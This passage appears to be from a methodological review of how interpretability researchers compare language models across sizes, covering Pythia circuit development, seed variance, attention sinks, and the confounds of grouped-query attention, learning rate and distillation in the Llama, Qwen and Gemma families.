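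The models learned each task after a similar amount of text, whatever their size. Most developed induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens, and the heads that copy the right name in the John-and-Mary task appeared between 2 and 8 billion. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models learn skills in order of how often they are needed to predict the training text, so models of every size would learn them at about the same points in training.

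On the John-and-Mary task, models from 410M to 2.8B learned fastest, while the 6.9B and 12B were about as slow as the 160M. Tigges and colleagues think there may be a limit to how fast the necessary attention heads can form. The two largest models also had the lowest learning rate, 40% of the 410M's, which may also have slowed them.

Individual heads changed roles during training, even after the models had learned the tasks. In the 160M model, one head in layer 4 began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and stopped at about 30 billion. Another head, which supplied the next item in a sequence, weakened towards the end of training while a head in a later layer took over.

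To find out whether the algorithm changed as well, Tigges and colleagues broke the John-and-Mary circuit into three steps. Some heads detect the repeated name, others use this information to steer attention away from it, and a last group copies the remaining name or lowers the score of the repeated one. For each step, they compared the damage from ablating the expected heads with the damage from ablating every component that could have affected that step. The expected heads generally accounted for more than half of the damage, and for more than 70% in the last step. These shares stayed stable through training and were high in the larger models too. However, the 160M model lacked one type of head that the larger models used to detect the repeated name.

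This is good evidence for a claim about mechanism, because the models' irregular shapes could have disrupted the pattern and did not. The evidence that circuits grow with model size is weaker. The number of components in the circuit correlated with model size at 0.6 for pronouns, 0.72 for names and for verbs, and 0.9 for years. But larger Pythia models also have more components in total, from 54 heads and MLP layers in the 70M to 1,056 in the 2.8B. If a circuit used the same share of the components in every model, its size would also correlate with parameter count at about 0.9 across these six models.

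The 1B model could show whether circuits grow with parameter count or with the number of components. It has more than twice as many parameters as the 410M but about a third as many components (144 against 408), so its circuits should be larger than the 410M's if they grow with parameter count and smaller if they grow with the number of components. The answer matters for Qwen2.5, where the 0.5B and 1.5B have almost the same number of components.

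### Circuits that differ without doing anything different

Comparing circuits across sizes also requires knowing how much they vary for reasons unrelated to the model. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this on five Pythia models from 70M to 1.4B, using a version of the induction task in which the repeated sequence has several tokens. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common in the Pile, and in a control condition sampled them according to their frequency. Three searches per condition in each model gave 75 circuits.

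In this study, a circuit is a set of connections between components. The circuits for different bands contained different connections, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger. A researcher could easily conclude that the models process rare and common tokens differently.

Further tests did not support that conclusion. Connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model above 70M, the connections shared by most bands alone recovered at least 99% of the circuit's performance. Repeated searches within one band returned different circuits that worked equally well. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore think the search picks one of many adequate circuits, because a model often has several routes for the same computation.

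A negative result like this could mean that the tests were too weak. To check, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the prompt under one cue and recalling a memorised answer under another. In the six models where ablations had confirmed that the rules used different components, the tests detected the difference. The tests could still have missed very small effects or differences between features inside one component.

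If the circuit in a 160M model shares only half its connections with the circuit in a 1.4B model, the difference may be search noise, and it means little until someone has run the search several times on each model. Keeping only the connections that appear in most runs gives a more stable circuit. Some of the change that Tigges and colleagues measured between checkpoints may also be search noise, although they used a different search method. Noise is less of a concern for their evidence about the three steps, which does not depend on which connections a search returned.

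Many studies test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of its components, including connections that the search did not select. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

### Ten training runs at each size

Each original Pythia model comes from a single training run. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) repeated the training with nine new random seeds at each of five sizes (14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M), which gives ten models per size with the original runs. A seed sets the starting weights and how the text is shuffled into batches.

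Average accuracy was similar across seeds and rose with size, except on tasks so hard that every model was guessing. Individual answers varied much more across seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Two models of the same size with different seeds had a kappa of about 0.5 at the end of training. A researcher who studies single prompts could therefore find differences between a 160M model and a 410M model that would also appear between two 160M models.

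Probe results were more stable. The researchers trained probes for seven properties of text, such as parts of speech and sentiment, and found similar results across seeds. Larger models represented these properties better, most clearly the ones related to meaning.

Two of the 50 runs were outliers in accuracy, both 410M models whose loss had suddenly jumped during training. If either had been the only public 410M model, it could have looked like a break in the size trend. Van der Wal and colleagues did not train models above 410M because of the cost, so their runs do not show how often this happens at larger sizes. It can happen there, since the original 1B had a similar problem in its first number format.

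The accuracy gap between model sizes also depends on when in training researchers measure it. Between updates 10,000 and 100,000, accuracy fell in every size below 410M, especially in the smallest. Comparing only the finished models therefore makes the benefit of size look larger than it did earlier in training.

Changing the seed in these runs changes both the starting weights and the order of the text. EleutherAI has also released 160M-parameter models that differ from the original only in their starting weights, so a researcher could separate the two effects.

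### Three models of about one billion parameters

The reverse design keeps size constant and varies everything else. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, compared Pythia 1B with OLMo 1B and with OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that has 7 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion for each token. Xu tracked two kinds of attention head through training: induction heads and attention-sink heads, which attend mostly to the first token.

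In all three models, induction heads appeared within about the first 2% of training, but attention sinks developed very differently. According to Xu's layer-by-layer counts, sinks made up 58% of heads in Pythia 1B and 81% in OLMo 1B by the end of training. A ladder with a Pythia-like model at one size and an OLMo-like model at the next would show a large change in sinks even if the two sizes were almost the same.

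Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B differ in more than their training text, which Xu treats as the only difference because both are dense models of the same size. OLMo has 16 heads per layer where Pythia has 8, and it trained on about 3 trillion tokens, ten times as many. Training length could explain about half of the difference in sinks, since OLMo had sinks in only 70% of its heads after 264 billion tokens, close to the length of Pythia's whole run. Pythia was ahead earlier in training, with sinks in 30% of its heads at 21 billion tokens, while OLMo had none at 52 billion in the layer counts Xu gives.

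Xu also describes the growth of sinks in OLMo as a sharp transition, from 7% to 70% of heads between neighbouring checkpoints. But those checkpoints are 147 billion tokens apart, about half of Pythia's entire training, so the change may have been gradual.

In all three models, no sink appeared in the first two layers at any checkpoint, and only about a third of the heads in either the early or the final induction circuit were in both. This partial overlap is consistent with Tigges and colleagues' finding that heads change roles in Pythia, and extends it to models with different architectures and training text.

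### Fully open families

OLMo is fully open: its developers publish the training data as well as the weights. Researchers can therefore measure differences in data between sizes, as Merullo and colleagues did when they counted how often facts appeared in OLMo's training text. But a fully open family is not necessarily a controlled suite. For example, releases of OLMo 1B differ in whether their embeddings are tied.

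Public checkpoints can also start too late to show how induction heads form. Most Pythia models formed these heads soon after 2 billion tokens, but the earliest checkpoints Xu could use were at 2 billion tokens for OLMo 1B and 20 billion for OLMoE. OLMoE already had the heads at its first public checkpoint, so researchers can't study how they formed, as they can with Pythia.

Later OLMo generations, including OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, need the same checks of attention, embeddings and training data as Gemma or Qwen. With a fully open family, researchers can look up the training data details too.

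### What small suites cannot test

Even the largest Pythia model is weak by current standards. Biderman and colleagues report that the 12B model scored 32% on the harder set of a school science test and 22% on a test of logical reasoning. Both tests are multiple-choice, and guessing gives about 25%. Researchers cannot use Pythia to find the circuits for skills that its models lack.

Hanna and Ameisen found consistent planning in Qwen3 only at 14B, while the largest Pythia model has 12B parameters and was trained on far less text. The newer open-sci-ref models offer better control over training data but are much smaller.

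Training a more capable controlled suite would take much more compute. Llama 3.1 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, 50 times as many as each Pythia model. Training the same eight Pythia sizes on that much text would take nearly 7 million A100 hours, not counting any retraining to correct mistakes.

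## What can be inferred from a few sizes that differ in several ways

Controlled suites are too small and too weak for many questions, so researchers will go on comparing commercial models that differ in several ways at once. A simple equation shows how much they can learn from such a comparison. Suppose a researcher measures some property y, such as a probe's score, in models of N billion parameters:

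y = a + b·log₁₀(N) + c·D + e

The intercept a sets the overall level, and the slope b is the gain for each tenfold increase in size. D is 1 for models with a certain departure and 0 for the others, so c is the amount the departure adds. The noise e covers everything else, including the choice of prompts and the random seed, which changes results even between models of the same size.

### Three scores and four unknowns

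Llama 2 has three public sizes, and only the 70B uses grouped-query attention (GQA), so D is 0 for the 7B and 13B and 1 for the 70B. Besides the noise, the equation has three unknowns, a, b and c, and three scores always determine them exactly. The fit would be perfect even if the scores were random, so it isn't evidence for the equation.

The learning rate needs its own step, which makes four unknowns. Meta halved the learning rate for the same model that got GQA, so D has the same values for both steps and the scores determine only the sum of the two steps. Testing the models on more prompts would reduce the noise but would not separate the steps. Adding the unreleased 34B would not separate them either, because it has both changes.

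The following scores are invented to show what this means in practice.

| | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented score | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Size alone, 0.20 per tenfold increase | 0.595 | 0.649 | 0.795 |
| Size, 0.15 per tenfold increase, plus a step of 0.05 at 70B | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

A trend in size alone fits all three scores to within 0.01. A weaker size trend plus a step for the change in attention and learning rate fits them exactly, but it has three unknowns, so it would fit any three scores. The two explanations predict different scores for a 70B with multi-head attention (MHA) and the higher learning rate, about 0.80 if only size matters and 0.75 if the step is real. No such model exists, so the three scores cannot settle which explanation is right.

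The estimated step is also very sensitive to noise. The 7B and 13B are close in size, so a small error in either score changes the slope a lot, and extending the line to 70B increases the error. If the 13B had scored 0.65 instead of 0.64, the slope would be 0.19 and the step only 0.01. Independent errors of about 0.01 in each score produce an error of about 0.05 in the step, which is as large as the step itself.

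Errors of that size are realistic. *Gemma 2* reports how much its models' scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, varied across 12 combinations of formatting and evaluation method. The standard deviation was 2.1 points out of 100 for the 2B model and about 1 point for the 9B and 27B.

### Which number counts as size

The equation also assumes that researchers know N. Developers name models by rounded parameter counts, which include the embedding table. That table grows in proportion to width, while the layers grow roughly with the square of the width, so embeddings take up a larger share of small models.

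| Model | All parameters (billions) | Non-embedding parameters (billions) | Embedding share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.61 | 2.02 | 23% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.24 | 8.32 | 10% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27.23 | 26.05 | 4% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.49 | 0.35 | 29% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.54 | 1.31 | 15% |
| Qwen2-72B | 72.71 | 70.21 | 3% |

Qwen, Alibaba's model team, says it ties embeddings in small Qwen2 models to save parameters. A second matrix would add 0.14 billion parameters to the 0.5B model. The Qwen2 announcement lists Qwen2-7B at 7.07 billion parameters in one table and 7.6 billion in another. The larger figure is almost certainly right, because the layer widths and head counts that Yang and colleagues report also give 7.6 billion.

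Researchers can also measure size by something other than parameters. *Think Fast* (2026), which estimates how long a task models can complete without writing out their reasoning, plots open-weight models against total parameters, active parameters, number of layers and pretraining compute.

The slope of a score against model size depends on how size is measured. Gemma 2 27B has about 10 times as many parameters as the 2B, 13 times as many non-embedding parameters and, if compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, nearly 70 times as much pretraining compute. If a score rose by 0.10 between these two models, the slope per tenfold increase would be 0.10 by total parameters, 0.09 by non-embedding parameters and 0.05 by compute. Slopes from Gemma 2 and Llama 2 are therefore not comparable unless they use the same measure. Compute needs particular care because Meta used the same number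 of tokens for every Llama 2 size, while Google varied the number across Gemma 2 sizes.

The difference between total and non-embedding parameters is small enough to ignore for most claims about trends. It matters more for claims about thresholds among the smallest models, where embeddings are at least a quarter of the total.

### Llama 1 as a comparison for Llama 2

Researchers can get around some of these problems by finding a family in which the same differences are distributed differently across the sizes. For Llama 2, the obvious candidate is the first Llama generation. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) describes models of 7B, 13B, 33B and 65B, all with MHA, and Meta released all four to researchers.

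| Step between sizes | Learning rate | Attention | Pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, 7B to 13B | same | same | same |
| Llama 1, 13B to 33B | halves | same | 1.0 to 1.4 trillion |
| Llama 1, 33B to 65B | same | same | same |
| Llama 2, 7B to 13B | same | same | same |
| Llama 2, 13B to 70B | halves | MHA to GQA | same |

In both Llama 1 and Llama 2, the learning rate halves above 13B, and the 7B, 13B and largest models have the same numbers of layers and heads in both generations. If some internal property jumps between 13B and 70B in Llama 2 but not between 13B and 65B in Llama 1, the lower learning rate is probably not enough to cause the jump, and GQA becomes a more likely cause. If the property jumps in both, GQA isn't needed to explain it.

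Llama 1's larger models trained on 40% more tokens than its smaller ones, in the same proportions from each source, so the extra text could hide or create a jump between sizes. Llama 2 used a different data mix and longer training sequences, which limits comparison between the two generations. Both generations also use a lower learning rate for their larger models, so comparing them can't separate the effect of learning rate from that of size.

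The effect of size is easier to isolate within the two matched pairs in Llama 1. The 7B and 13B models share a learning rate, a form of attention and a training token count, as do the 33B and 65B. A trend that appears within both pairs probably comes from size. Very few families have two such pairs.

The MMLU scores in Touvron and colleagues' Llama 2 paper show why a comparison family is useful. For each generation, a straight line through the 7B and 13B scores, fitted using the sizes in the models' names, gives a prediction for the largest model's score.

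| Generation | 7B | 13B | Largest model, predicted | Largest model, actual | Apparent step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 35.1 | 46.9 | 77.6 | 63.4 | −14.2 |
| Llama 2 | 45.3 | 54.8 | 80.6 | 68.9 | −11.7 |

The equation puts the Llama 2 70B nearly 12 points short, but Llama 1 has an even larger apparent step without GQA. Much of the shortfall in both families is probably the trend flattening as scores rise, which the equation wrongly treats as a step because it assumes a straight line. A researcher with only the three Llama 2 sizes couldn't detect this error and might attribute the whole shortfall to GQA and the lower learning rate.

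### Qwen1.5 and Qwen2

In Qwen1.5, the 32B and 110B models use GQA, while the 7B, 14B and 72B use MHA. Qwen states in the 72B's model card that it had left GQA out of the release for the time being, except at 32B. Because the attention type switches back and forth as size increases, researchers can use these five models to estimate the trend with size separately from the shift associated with GQA.

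| Qwen1.5 | Attention | MMLU (knowledge) | BBH (hard reasoning) | MATH (competition mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | MHA | 61.0 | 40.2 | 20.3 |
| 14B | MHA | 67.6 | 53.7 | 29.2 |
| 32B | GQA | 73.4 | 66.8 | 36.1 |
| 72B | MHA | 77.5 | 65.5 | 34.1 |
| 110B | GQA | 80.4 | 74.8 | 49.6 |
| Estimated step for the GQA models | | +0.7 | +7.0 | +7.6 |

The last row is a least-squares fit of the equation to the published scores. It suggests that the GQA models do no better than expected for their size on general knowledge, but much better on reasoning and mathematics. The 32B scores higher than the 72B on both reasoning and mathematics.

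GQA is very unlikely to be the cause, because it changed scores by a point or so at most in the matched pairs that developers trained. But the 32B and 110B also came out after the other sizes. The Qwen team's first Qwen1.5 announcement lists six sizes, and these two are not among them. Any change the team made to its data or recipe in the meantime would therefore show up in the same step as GQA.

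Qwen plays down such changes in its announcements. It describes GQA as almost the only architectural difference in the 32B. For the 110B, it says that it did not change the training recipes "drastically" and credits the improvement over the 72B to size. But size alone is unlikely to explain the mathematics score, which rose by 15.5 points from 72B to 110B, more than the 13.8 points it gained from 7B to 72B. A modest change in the training data seems a better explanation.

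Comparing the Qwen1.5 sizes can separate the effect of size from the combined effect of GQA and a later release, but it can't separate those two from each other. The comparison is most useful when an internal property rises smoothly through all five sizes, because then neither GQA nor the later recipe has much effect on it, unless their effects cancel out.

Qwen1.5 7B and 72B both use MHA, while Qwen2 uses GQA at every size. Comparing the 7B and 72B models within each generation can therefore show whether a size trend depends on the form of attention. A trend that appears in both generations requires neither form. A difference between the generations at the same size is much harder to interpret, because Alibaba also increased the training data from 3 trillion to 7 trillion tokens.

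### When an uncontrolled ladder is good enough

Researchers who use commercial families have three reasonable defences, and each works for some claims and not for others.

A finding that holds across models that differ in several ways can be more robust than one from a controlled suite. *Weight Patching* tested its method on Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 2 13B to see whether its main observations held across sizes and generations. The largest of these models uses multi-head attention and the two smaller ones use grouped-query attention, so a result that holds in all three doesn't depend on the form of attention. This reasoning works well for claims that something is the same at every size, but not for claims about trends, because a difference that changes together with size can produce a trend by itself.

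The argument also depends on the models being independent, so it is weaker when the developer made one model by pruning or distilling another, as with the Llama 3B and 8B or the Gemma 2 sizes. Aamir and Bin Adil handle this well by using only the 8B as the Llama evidence for one finding.

Models listed as separate families can also be related. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) tests how far answer text overrides the rest of a model's written reasoning, and it lists five families or lines. Two of them are Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which is a Qwen2.5 mathematics model fine-tuned on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The paper bases its claim that the effect is not specific to one family on Qwen, Phi and Mistral, which correctly counts the Qwen models as one family.

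Another defence is that developers deploy models built this way. Someone who wants to monitor Gemma 2 27B needs a probe that works on the 27B as Google trained it, not on a hypothetical 27B trained by distillation. For claims about particular models, the differences other than size are part of what the researcher wants to know about.

Using a trend across a few sizes to predict larger or later models is unreliable, because it assumes that developers will keep changing the same things at the same sizes, and they don't. Alibaba used grouped-query attention (GQA) at two sizes in Qwen1.5 and at every size in Qwen2, so a size trend in Qwen1.5 that came from GQA would have disappeared in Qwen2.

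The last argument for inferring the effect of size from these models is that size has a large effect and most of the other differences between them have small ones. Readers can check this for benchmark scores using the Gemma Team's ablations.

| Change | Gain in average score |
|---|---|
| MHA to GQA, in a 9B model | 0.5 |
| A wider 9B model to a deeper one with as many parameters | 1.2 |
| Training from scratch to distillation, in a 2B model | 7.4 |
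| Gemma 2 2B to 9B | 20.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B to 27B | 4.2 |

These averages cover different sets of benchmarks, so they are only roughly comparable. Even so, the gain from 2B to 9B is far larger than the effect of any departure in the table. The gain from 9B to 27B is smaller than the effect of distillation, which is one of the things that changes at that step, so the defence works only for the step from 2B to 9B.

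Nobody has separately measured how most of the differences other than size affect the models' internal properties. The experiments on attention sinks showed that models can predict text equally well and still differ internally.

The effect of size on a model's activations can also be small. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) measures how tree-like the arrangement of those activations is. The researchers found average shifts with size of only −0.029 and +0.035 within families. On a set of programming prompts, two models derived from Qwen2.5 7B, one specialised for mathematics and one for code, differed by 0.256, more than seven times as much. The researchers warn against attributing such gaps to one cause, since the effects of architecture, tokenizer, data and post-training are mixed together. To attribute a difference of 0.03 on this measure to size, a researcher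 would have to rule out even slight differences in training data.

### What researchers can do, from cheapest to most expensive

The easiest step is to make an audit table, which takes a few hours with the developers' documents. It should have a row for each step between neighbouring sizes, like the Llama table above, and a column for each property that could matter, including the form of attention, head size, MLP ratio, embedding tying, the teacher or parent model, token count, data mixture and learning rate. If the developer does not disclose something, the entry should be "unknown", because a blank looks as if nothing changed.

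The table should include differences that researchers introduce themselves. *Attention Satisfies* stored the weights of Llama 2 70B as 8-bit numbers to fit the model on one GPU, a common compromise for the largest model in a ladder. Aamir and Bin Adil found that two 16-bit formats changed about one in ten of their labels compared with 32-bit, so they ran all eight of their models in 32-bit.

Lower precision can also affect small models more than large ones. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), a study of compressed models, cites an evaluation in which the same further compression left a 14B model's accuracy on school mathematics at 89% but cut a 1.5B model's from 59.1% to 46.5%. Using the same precision at every size is therefore necessary but may not be enough for a fair comparison, and full precision is safer if the hardware allows it.

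The next step is to drop the odd size and see whether the conclusion changes, which takes almost no extra work because the researcher already has the results. Leaving out Qwen1.5's 32B and 110B gives three sizes with MHA, and their mathematics scores rise steadily (20.3, 29.2 and 34.1), whereas the scores for the full set rise and fall. It is best to report the results both ways, since dropping models after seeing the data makes it easy to pick the answer one wants. Dropping a size also shortens ladders that are already short. Llama 2 without the 70B, for example, has only two sizes, which can show a direction but not a threshold.

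Experiments that disable attention heads should also use comparable units at every size, which takes some extra runs but no new models. Reporting results for both single heads and whole key-value groups, as *A Implies B* does, makes them much easier to compare with results from other models.

Replication in other families takes more work because it means repeating the whole analysis. The choice of families matters more than their number, and the audit tables can guide it. Llama 2 switches to GQA between 13B and 70B, Qwen1.5 uses it at 32B and 110B but not at 72B, and Pythia never uses it. If the same threshold appears at about the same size in all three, GQA can't be the explanation. The same result in three families that all switch to GQA at large sizes would be much weaker evidence against that explanation.

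It helps to choose the models and the measure before seeing results. Vega-Barbas and colleagues named their four pairs of models in advance. If they had tested only the Claude and Mistral pairs, they would have found a consistent effect of size that the other two families contradict.

Training a small matched pair takes the most compute of any option, but it is the only one that measures a departure directly. The two models should differ only in the departure that the audit identified as most likely to matter. The compute needed depends mainly on model size and the amount of training text. Touvron and colleagues report using 184,320 GPU hours on Nvidia A100s to train Llama 2 7B on 2 trillion tokens. If compute is proportional to parameters and tokens, training a 0.5B model on 100 billion tokens would take about 660 hours, and training both designs with two random seeds each would take about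 2,600. That is feasible for many academic groups, and the second seed gives a rough idea of how much of any difference is noise.

If the matched pair shows that GQA adds 0.05 to the invented score above, c is known, and the researcher has to fit only the intercept and slope to the three Llama 2 scores. That leaves one score to check whether the trend is straight. The learning rate would still need its own matched pair, and an effect measured at 0.5B may be larger or smaller at 70B. With enough compute, the researcher could train a second pair at a few times the size to see whether the effect changes.
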